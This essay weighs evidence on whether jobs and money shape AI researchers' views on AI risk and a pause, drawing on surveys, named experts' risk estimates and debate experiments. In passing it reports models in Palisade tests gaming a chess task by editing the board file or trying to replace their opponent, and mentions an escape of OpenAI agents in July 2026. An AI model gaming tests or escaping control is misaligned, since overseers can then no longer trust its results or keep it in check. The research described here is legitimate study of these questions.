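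The evidence about Coxon is more specific. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including one belonging to Encode's general counsel. This suggests that somebody planned the announcement, as people often do when they want press coverage, but it is no reason to doubt that Coxon meant what he wrote. Only weeks earlier, Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier.

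The personal ties are weaker evidence. People who have worried about AI for a decade tend to know one another and to have joined the same forum, so these ties would exist even if each person had reached their opinion alone. The Stanford Review article does not check whether opponents of a slowdown have fewer such ties. It gives no evidence that anyone in the alleged network planned the attack on Hugging Face, and it acknowledges that a slowdown might well reduce the danger.

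The article is also hard to reconcile with Ngo's essay. Ngo argues that the influence of effective altruism helped to make alignment researchers too accommodating towards AI companies, while the article says the same movement is manoeuvring the companies into slowing down. They could both be partly right, since Ngo is describing the past decade and the article one summer. But if membership of the movement can explain both silence about the companies and a campaign to restrain them, it does little to explain either. Christiano, whom the article counts as an effective altruist, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent in September.

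A quieter dispute concerns Palisade Research, which runs experiments on AI models and presents the results to the public. One commenter said that people could roughly guess Palisade's findings from its opinions, and asked whether this was "motivated research". A member of its staff replied that a group that believes cigarettes cause cancer will probably find that they do, and should be judged on whether it reports negative results and avoids overstating positive ones. The staff had expected some models to cheat at chess by editing the file that recorded the board, but had not predicted which models would do so, or that some would try to replace their opponent. They publish their transcripts and code, and say openly that they don't think today's models pose a danger of loss of control.

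Palisade also tries to persuade. In 2025 its staff held about 65 sessions with small groups of paid participants to find out which explanations of AI risk people misunderstood, so that they could make better videos. Sceptics can use its published transcripts to check what happened in an experiment, but Palisade still chooses which experiments to run. A test designed to show that a model can cheat gives little idea of how often it would cheat in ordinary use.

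Pessimists may also have reputations to protect. People who predict catastrophe often say they would love to be wrong. violet hour, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks they would be glad of a good outcome that left their forecast looking reasonable at the time, but it is less clear that they would welcome proof that their reasoning had been bad. This could apply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, where researchers long doubted that anyone could align a system built with ordinary machine learning. Even Ngo, who admires much of the theoretical work in MIRI's tradition, thinks events have favoured Christiano's forecast of gradual progress over Yudkowsky's of a sudden leap. Someone who has spent a career on the harder version of the problem has a motive to believe that the hard part is still to come.

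Selection can also make alignment specialists more optimistic as a group, whether or not optimism is justified, because people who quickly conclude that alignment is hopeless will probably work on something else.

Social pressure also favours different sides in different circles. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, one organiser of private events wrote that a job at an AI company, especially on capabilities, badly damages a person's reputation among their friends. Among those friends, someone who doubts the case for a halt has a reason to keep quiet. Another participant deliberately keeps a distance from anyone who has taken such a job. Others complained that company researchers get the invitations to speak while theorists who stayed out of the companies go unnoticed.

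Campaign groups may also need alarm to raise money, just as companies need confidence. The rewards for individuals look small. A co-lead of PauseAI's German branch wrote in the same discussion that they had quit their job to campaign unpaid and had almost no money left. While writing the comment, they also noticed themselves thinking about how it might bring them status and donations.

### Warnings as marketing or a bid for regulation

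Critics outside both camps suspect that Anthropic's warnings are fear marketing or a bid for rules that favour established companies. If warnings were good marketing, publicity staff should have welcomed them. But a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, remembers staff advising researchers to tell anyone who asked about extinction that such alarmism was not useful and came from science fiction, and then to turn the conversation to health or climate. Relaxing this rule took months of internal argument, and supporting safety work became good for a person's standing only later. This suggests that a public warning was a liability at DeepMind in those years, but it is weak evidence about companies in 2026. The former staff member declined to say more about DeepMind's attitude to other companies, because the old training in caution "run[s] too deep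 even now".

If the regulatory charge is right, companies will support rules that cost their rivals more than themselves. The 2025 critic accuses Anthropic of weakening SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. According to The Stanford Review, Anthropic is also the largest contributor to Representative Jay Obernolte's campaign committee and the second largest to Representative Ted Lieu's, and both men introduced AI bills two days after the Hugging Face attack was disclosed. A company seeking protection from competition would do these things, but so would one that sincerely wanted good rules and thought SB 1047 was a poor bill.

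The content of a proposal is a better clue to motive than the lobbying. Compulsory tests and paperwork burden a small company more than Anthropic. Limits that start at a high level of capability affect the leading companies first and leave small ones alone. A general slowdown is harder to classify, because it would cost the leaders revenue but also spare them the expense of racing and protect their lead. The DeepMind researcher pointed out in the 2025 exchange that companies might break competition law if they agreed to a slowdown among themselves.

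### Which charges can be tested

Each charge about motives is more useful if the people making it can say what evidence would count against it, and if it does not apply equally well to them.

| Charge | What would count against it | Could it apply to the accusers? |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers rationalise what they want to do | They abandon attractive projects when the safety case for them fails | Yes. Campaigners also rely on guesses about what would happen otherwise |
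| Shares and enjoyable work make people oppose a pause | Researchers with no shares and no laboratory career oppose it as often | Partly. Campaigners would lose jobs and standing if the danger faded |
| Companies drop safety policies under pressure | A company keeps a promise that loses it money or its lead | Rarely tested, since campaign groups make few promises that cost as much |
| A coordinated network manufactured the demand for a slowdown | Opponents of a slowdown have just as many ties to the network | Yes, if the accusers also have allies and donors |
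| Advocates design research to persuade | They publish results that weaken their message | Yes. Company safety teams also choose what to test |
| Pessimists protect their reputations | They revise their forecasts after a failed prediction | Yes. Optimists who joined companies have reputations too |
| Company warnings serve the company | It backs rules that hurt it more than its rivals | Yes. Rivals gain if the public ignores the warnings |

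Some versions of these charges would fit any behaviour. The early-2026 essay's theory predicts that companies will break safety promises, and it treats any promise they keep as one that required little sacrifice. The theory is testable only where the essay states in advance how large a sacrifice would count against it, as with the Pentagon dispute. Ngo's proposal to presume rationalisation has a similar weakness, because someone with a good but uncheckable reason looks the same as someone with a bad one. The Stanford Review ends by asking whether AI safety is a distraction from the network's "ultimate motives", but never names those motives, so nothing could disprove the suggestion.

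Ngo's best evidence is that Altman gave a reason for speeding up AI and then pursued a plan that contradicted it. Anyone can check a stated reason against later conduct without knowing the speaker's private motives. The same check works equally well on a campaigner who says that a group wants only a temporary pause and then opposes every condition for ending it.

Accusers differ in how far they apply their theories to themselves. In *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise*, enfascination complains about authors who predict that readers will disagree for motivated reasons but don't admit that they might have such reasons too. The 2025 critic does warn readers that the critic may also be untrustworthy, having given great weight to future generations and animals and put the chance of catastrophe at two in three if companies follow their current plans.

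Ngo accepts that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him. One reader told him that his attacks on the field had also earned him status, perhaps more than he'd had at OpenAI. The researcher Jan Kulveit added that integrity is hard to reward, because people who refuse to take part in the first place get almost no credit. His group in Prague chose not to publish ideas that might have advanced capabilities, and for years it struggled to keep staff and find funding. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for standing up to OpenAI, became well known because he had worked there. As a result, the public mostly hears criticism from people who once took part.

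Christiano has both faced these charges and made one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he complained that alignment researchers gravitate to whatever work is most tractable and aren't picky about which problems it solves. His appointment to OpenAI's nonprofit board is now a test of such charges. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A critic who also once had ties to OpenAI replied that anyone affiliated with it gives up the freedom to be honest about AI companies.

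Readers disagreed about whether this had already happened. Some said he had softened his tone because he was now a director, while another found the statement starker than his earlier writing. When a reader asked, he acknowledged that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement, which he had never mentioned in public. He said he held no shares in the company.

Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and the committee has formal authority to halt releases. If the committee halts a profitable release, or if Christiano criticises OpenAI in public while still a director, the critic was at least partly wrong. A year in which neither happens would not settle the question, because outsiders can't distinguish a director who sees no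 problem from one who sees a problem and keeps quiet.

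## Surveys and published risk estimates, by employer and stance

A survey could test the two explanations by asking the same people where they work, how hard they think alignment is and what they want governments to do. In the invented worlds described earlier, those answers were enough to identify the world where only employers shape stances. Most real surveys of AI experts ask for an estimate of risk rather than of how hard alignment is, and few publish results by employer.

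### Large surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024 it invited people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before to take part. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied (about 10%), and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had contacted by mistake. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. According to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

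Asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the same researchers chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the risk question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Even if everyone who chose a slower pace belonged to that 51%, about 17% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more and didn't choose a slower pace, assuming that similar people answered both questions. Working at an AI company is unlikely to explain most of these cases, because AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, as those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample.

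Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Support for a slowdown may have grown since the earlier survey, but the two results don't measure a trend, because favouring a slowdown is different from being most optimistic about a slower pace.

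The wording of survey questions can have large effects on the answers. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the date was 2098. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to that survey's framing and its links with effective altruism. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

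In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in more than 90 countries, and 4,260 replied, according to Tech Brew (2025). The survey did not ask for probabilities. Some 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say they believe it is the largest survey of its kind.

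The team also asked "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%. The share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry.

That equality counts a little against the idea that employers shape beliefs, but "industry" includes far more than the companies that train frontier models. With shares this small, one group could also be twice as worried as the other with a gap of only three percentage points. The question also measures belief poorly. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction may still worry most about fake news, because it is happening now. Portfolio makes a similar point to explain why the UCL result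 does not refute the AI Impacts one.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, runs a standing panel on AI. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. This is a difference between people in different jobs, but it concerns how capable AI will become, not how hard it will be to align. The comparison is also between a panel's forecasts and the claims of executives who have products to sell.

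The Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" path to 2030, and the average answer was 23%. It first published this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a reader complained. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction risk from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. That range left out seven people who put the risk at exactly zero.

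### Surveys that record where people work

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest to asking the same people where they work, how hard they think alignment is and what they think should be done about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 (about 10%) took part, though only 87 reached the last part of the survey. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which is close to a belief about how hard alignment is. They also chose when the world should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research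 than the best human scientists.

The main divide was between safety researchers and everyone else, while academics and industry staff gave similar answers. On the claim about turning AI off, academics averaged 2.93, industry staff 2.71 and safety researchers 1.29. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the averages were 3.27, 3.57 and 1.57 respectively.

But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of them came from the research fellowship that supported Field's survey, so they may have shared mentors and reading lists. The industry figures are similarly consistent with a group of 14 people.

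Preferences about when to build AGI did vary with beliefs. People who wanted AGI soon rated the claim about turning AI off at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for people who wanted AGI never to be built. The belief explanation predicts this pattern, but motivated reasoning could also produce it if people who want AGI for other reasons persuade themselves that they could switch it off.

People familiar with ideas from AI safety also tended to be more concerned. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with the view that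 people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who are already worried may also read more about their worry. In a small experiment within his survey, each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the other was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Beliefs moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. A few minutes' reading is very little compared with years in the field, so the experiment leaves both explanations open.

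In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers' employers were associated with their beliefs about AI, but less obviously with their views on policy. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while more of the academics saw major obstacles. Opinion was split on "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments once AI crosses them.

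Researchers from several kinds of organisation objected to red lines. One at a frontier company thought that verifying compliance would be extremely difficult. Another feared that a fixed limit might ban harmless progress. A former company researcher wanted rules that could adapt, and a researcher at a non-profit preferred compulsory reporting. Almost everyone favoured measures to make companies more transparent, whatever they thought about the pace of progress.

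The interviews also suggest that universities constrain what people say. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the idea of runaway self-improvement risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared losing funding if they talked about it, whereas company leaders encouraged such discussions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an event held by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, traces academics' wariness of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. If academics do hold back, they may sound less worried than they are, and comparing them with company staff would understate how much working at a company reduces concern.

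Some academics, however, think the risk is high. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low, and some thought nobody knew enough to say. A university has no obvious financial stake in either answer, but the three highest estimates came from one workplace, so colleagues may persuade one another, or like-minded people may end up working together.

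### Differences between safety organisations

The clearest published breakdown by organisation dates from May 2021, when Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who researched long-term risks from AI. Of these, 44 replied (about 38%). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. This question is closer than most risk questions to measuring beliefs about how hard alignment is, because it leaves out deliberate misuse. He also asked about the risk from doing too little technical safety research, but did not ask about policy.

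On the question about AI systems' behaviour, the mean was about 40% and the median 30%. The five people who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, while those at OpenAI averaged about 21%. People who named any employer other than MIRI averaged 28%. Nobody said they worked at DeepMind.

Selection could account for the fourfold gap between the two employers without anybody changing their mind. MIRI has long had doubts about alignment, so few optimists would have wanted to work there. The survey does not show what respondents thought before they were hired.

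Another survey of safety and governance researchers, from August 2020, shows how much such averages depend on who runs the survey. It had 75 replies from 135 invitations. The estimates were lower than Bensinger's, with a mean of 23% and a median of 10%, although the organisers asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, which should have made them higher. Only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Respondents to the 2020 survey also chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he thought the risk was high.

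People may give lower risk estimates in public than they believe, because a high number sounds strange. In a discussion of Bensinger's survey results, one researcher admitted feeling uneasy about answering 65% in the 2020 survey when colleagues they respected would say 10%, even though they thought the survey was anonymous. The discussion included a rough test for this. If such unease were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements. Bensinger's did, but another commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions had produced notably lower estimates than his. The evidence for understatement is therefore weak.

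### The summit survey and the objection to selected samples

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey and allowed the organisers to publish their replies. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people put the risk at 70% or higher.

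The survey asked which areas most needed significantly more money and effort, allowing up to three choices, but did not ask about a halt. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were the most popular. Technical safety research came 10th of 14, chosen by 15%. On a separate question about kinds of risk, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

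Respondents may have ranked technical research low for several reasons. They may think alignment is too hard to solve in time without government action, or that it is going well, a point the attendees were still debating. They may think technical research already has enough money, since the question was about additional spending. Some may run policy organisations that would benefit, but the organisers published no breakdown by employer, so nobody can check this. One respondent wanted a separate, much better funded category for a slowdown or pause because the alternatives looked so fragile.

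A critic complained that the summit's organisers had chosen guests partly because they held similar views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. Another commenter listed groups that the summit might have neglected, including MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning and Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

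One of the organisers acknowledged that the guests came from a particular circle, as would be expected at a meeting about existential risk. But the organiser thought many people had answered before reading the memos, and noted that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent.

The objection is strongest against the averages. People who think AGI is a century away rarely become leaders in AI safety, and people who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and go to other meetings. The median of 25% is therefore weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. The wide spread is harder to dismiss, because if estimates still range from 5% to 95% in a group chosen for similar views, sharing a social circle and perhaps some donors has not produced agreement about risk.

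Self-selection can substantially change a survey's average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean risk estimate of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, surveyed before it began. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question for AI Impacts in 2023 gave a mean estimate of 16.2%. Some of the gap may reflect two years of AI progress between the surveys and a change in wording, since the Harvard question concerned "unimpeded" development. But people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to attend such an event.

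The following table compares the questions in the surveys that bear most directly on employers and beliefs.

| Survey | Replies | Employer | Question about danger | Policy preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 analysed (10% replied) | No separate result for AI companies | Risk estimate | Preferred pace of development |
| UCL, summer 2024 | 4,260 | Academia or industry | Biggest worry | Only as a worry (4% named regulation) |
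| Field, 2025 | 111 (10%) | Academia, industry or safety research | Agreement with nine statements | When to build AGI |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 interviews | 25 (14%) | AI company, former AI company, academia, other | Risk from automating AI research | Red lines |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 (38%) | Organisation, if the person gave it | Risk from AI that does not do what its deployers intend | None |
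| Summit, February 2026 | 59 who allowed publication | None published | Risk estimate | Spending priorities |

### Ten people compared

Readers can match a named person's estimate to their job and to what they ask for in public, which is an advantage over survey samples. The next table does this for ten people. Several of the figures come from interviews in autumn 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton and Yudkowsky. Irving gave his estimate in a Palisade Research video series, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave his in an online discussion of the summit survey. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic, gave his in 2023, when he worked for Meta.

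| Person | Position | Risk estimate | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | No percentage, but "everyone dies" if companies build superhuman AI with present methods | A worldwide halt, enforced by air strikes if necessary |
| Jaan Tallinn | Investor in Anthropic | Extinction within a few years if nobody acts | A moratorium on further training |
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About half for extinction, like a coin toss | More than a coordinated slowdown, since companies could stop on their own |
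| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | "Like 35%" for AI takeover in the next ten years | Chiefly technical safeguards against models that may be misaligned |
| Paul Christiano | Board of OpenAI's non-profit parent | 4% for a catastrophic loss of control within a year, 15% within three | Safety measures that outsiders can verify |
| Joe Carlsmith | Anthropic | Double digits for AI destroying humanity's future | Global restraint on building superintelligence |
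| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Above 10% for AI killing everyone within ten years | More research on alignment and oversight |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Retired academic, formerly Google | 10% for extinction within ten years "seems not an unreasonable estimate" | Caution |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | No figure here, but he believes powerful AI can be built safely | Compulsory tests and a slower pace, but no halt |
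| Yann LeCun | Meta at the time | Below 1% (2023) | No pause (he opposed the one proposed in 2023) |

People with similar risk estimates ask for different things. Carlsmith, Hubinger and Hinton all put the risk at about 10% or more, but only Carlsmith of the three is listed as asking for global restraint. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. He told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk.

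Amodei and Irving both want AI development to slow, but Amodei thinks powerful AI can be built safely and Irving thinks extinction is as likely as not. Their disagreement is partly about politics. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination and could stop without waiting for one another.

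Employment alone doesn't explain what people ask for either. Amodei, Hubinger and Carlsmith all work for Anthropic, but they make different public requests. Jeffrey Ladish, another participant in Palisade's series, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Still, nobody in the table who works for an AI company asks their employer to stop on its own. The people who come nearest to demanding an immediate stop are a campaigner, an investor and a researcher who has left the companies. This could be because companies constrain what their employees say, or because people who want a stop tend not to work for them.

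Risk estimates seem to matter at the extremes. Yudkowsky thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone and wants a halt, while LeCun thinks the risk is negligible and opposed a pause. Between about 10% and 50%, a person's estimate poorly predicts which policy they support.

The ten well-known people in the table are not a representative sample. Journalists and interviewers prefer people with striking views, and people who have no estimate, or think such estimates are meaningless, have no number to list. Palisade acknowledges that it found participants for its interview series through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are over-represented. It filmed 22 people and had released 12 interviews when SMARTmania reported on the series. In her interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because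 an AI company pays her. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, claims that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, the table understates how much risk some company staff see.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Shlegeris's 35% looks much more alarming than Hubinger's 10%, but the two men are forecasting different events. An AI takeover need not kill everyone. Shlegeris says he mostly agrees with an analysis by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that a takeover has about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives a chance of extinction of about 9%, close to the estimates from Hubinger and Hinton. (It is not an exact match, since theirs cover only deaths within a decade.)

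Christiano's 15% covers only three years, so he may be more worried than his place near the low end of the table suggests. If the risk continued at the same average rate, the total over ten years would be about 42%, which is higher than Shlegeris's figure for a similar outcome. Christiano has not made that forecast, and he may expect the danger to fall as safety methods improve. Still, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

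Risk estimates are also hard to compare because "catastrophe" has no fixed meaning. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The threshold was roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a large enough financial crash would meet, so the result isn't comparable to Hinton's 10%. Hinton also warned that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

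A forecast may also assume that a policy is adopted. One reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Their low estimates would not show that regulation is unnecessary, because the estimates depend on it. Tallinn's forecast instead assumes that nobody acts.

Suppose one expert thinks that AI has a 40% chance of causing extinction without a treaty and a 5% chance with one, and that governments have a 60% chance of agreeing to a treaty. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5%, or 19%. A second expert also says 19%, but thinks a treaty would make no difference. If she campaigns for a treaty and he does not, an analyst who compared only their overall estimates in a survey might wrongly conclude that their employers explain the difference. Asking both experts for the risk with and without a treaty would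 show that they disagree about what a treaty can achieve.

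## Experiments on whether a role or a financial stake changes belief

Surveys of AI experts cannot easily show whether jobs change people's beliefs or people choose jobs that fit their beliefs. Random assignment rules out the second explanation, because the groups start out alike on average when chance decides who argues which side or who receives shares. A later difference must then come from the role or the shares. No researcher has randomly assigned people to AI companies, but economists and psychologists have randomly assigned people sides in a debate, roles in a lawsuit, sales commissions and small portfolios of shares.

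### Arguing a side

The strongest field evidence on roles comes from university debating. At international tournaments, the organisers randomly assign teams to speak for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare without any research. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four such tournaments, covering 19 motions. They asked debaters how likely it was that particular statements were true, each of which would help one side if it were. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, the statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone of open borders, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. Accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of a cash prize, so they had a financial reason to report their true beliefs.

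At the start of the tournament, before anyone had a side, the two groups' answers matched. After 15 minutes of preparation they were about 7 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that suited its case. The groups also differed by about 6 points when asked how likely the side supporting the motion was to win most of the other debates on it, which didn't depend on their own skill. The side a debater drew contains no information about Europe or any other topic, so the whole shift is bias. The debaters had a reason to report what they really thought, so their side influenced their beliefs and didn't just constrain what they said.

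An hour of debate did little to bring the two sides together. Afterward, debaters at the online tournaments could list more arguments against their own position (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). But the gap on facts narrowed only to 5 points and the gap in confidence widened to 8, and neither change was statistically significant. The next day, after at least one debate on another subject, about 80% of the effect on factual beliefs remained. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as the others on the facts, but just as much in their confidence.

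Part of the explanation is that debaters spent their preparation time thinking of arguments for their own side, then judged the question as if those arguments were a fair sample. Something similar could happen to a company researcher who spends the week on ways alignment might succeed, or to a campaigner who spends it on ways alignment might fail, even if neither wants to reach a particular conclusion.

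The third measure was how debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion. This resembles an advocacy stance more than the other two measures do. The assigned side had no clear effect on the division before the debate, and debaters' own politics predicted their choice much better. After the debate, the assigned side had a small effect, a fifth of a step on a nine-step scale. A role seems to change what people think is true more easily than it changes which causes they support, at least within a day.

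Laboratory studies usually find much larger effects. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave 94 people the same file on a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000 and made each one plaintiff or defendant. Some learned their role before they read the file, others only afterwards. The gap between the settlements that plaintiff and defendant considered fair was about $26,000 wider among pairs who knew their roles first than among those who learned them afterwards. The gap between their predictions of the judge's award was about $25,500 wider, although they stood to gain by predicting accurately.

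Of the laboratory studies, this is the only one that Schwardmann and colleagues know to have been replicated exactly. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reported results largely in line with the original, but with effects about half as large. The effect on fairness fell from 1.09 to 0.65 standard deviations, and the effect on predictions from 0.93 to 0.39. The debating effects are smaller again, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for the two kinds of belief. Schwardmann and colleagues found that, averaged over all three measures, their effect was about a fifth of the size typical in the laboratory. They suspect that journals prefer striking results and that laboratory researchers choose topics on which people polarise easily. The smaller figures are the better starting point for applying this work to AI companies.

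*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews evidence that self-serving bias makes negotiations fail, and that it arises because people evaluate the same information selectively. Babcock and Loewenstein also found that correcting the bias can reduce the number of failed negotiations. In a wage-bargaining experiment in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), strikes lasted longer the more the two parties disagreed about what wage was fair. Stark and Milyavsky report from earlier research that lawyers and law students are also prone to self-serving judgements when they represent a client.

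In the lawsuit experiment, people who read the file before they had a role were much less biased. A researcher who studied the case for and against hard alignment for years before joining Anthropic or a campaign group is in a similar position, at least for the arguments that existed then. But staff already have a role when they see new evidence. For example, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could support either side, and people working in the field knew which interpretation suited their employer when they read about it.

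### Money at stake

A role and a financial interest usually come together, but some experiments vary only the financial interest. Schwardmann and colleagues summarise one by Chen and Gesche (2017), who told some of 99 laboratory participants that they would earn a commission for recommending a particular investment. Those advisers were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. If they had only been lying to their clients, they would have had no reason to choose it themselves. In a similar study of 900 people by Gneezy and colleagues (2020), advisers' beliefs about what their clients would prefer depended heavily on whether they examined the investments before or after learning which one paid a commission.

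Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment that suggests why such a bias might persist. Participants took an intellectual test and bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by convincing others of their ability became more confident that they had done well, which made them more persuasive. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored higher. If AI companies and groups that campaign against AI promote their most persuasive speakers, they may therefore be promoting the people who most strongly believe their position.

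Paying people more to say something does not necessarily make them believe it more. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. People who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who received nothing. Those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that people paid $20 can attribute the lie to the money, while people paid $1 find it easier to decide that they meant what they said. The result deserves only modest weight because each comparison involved 40 people and nobody paid them to answer honestly. If it holds for careers, a very high salary for defending a company might constrain what people say without changing what they believe, which would make private opinions at the company more trustworthy than public ones.

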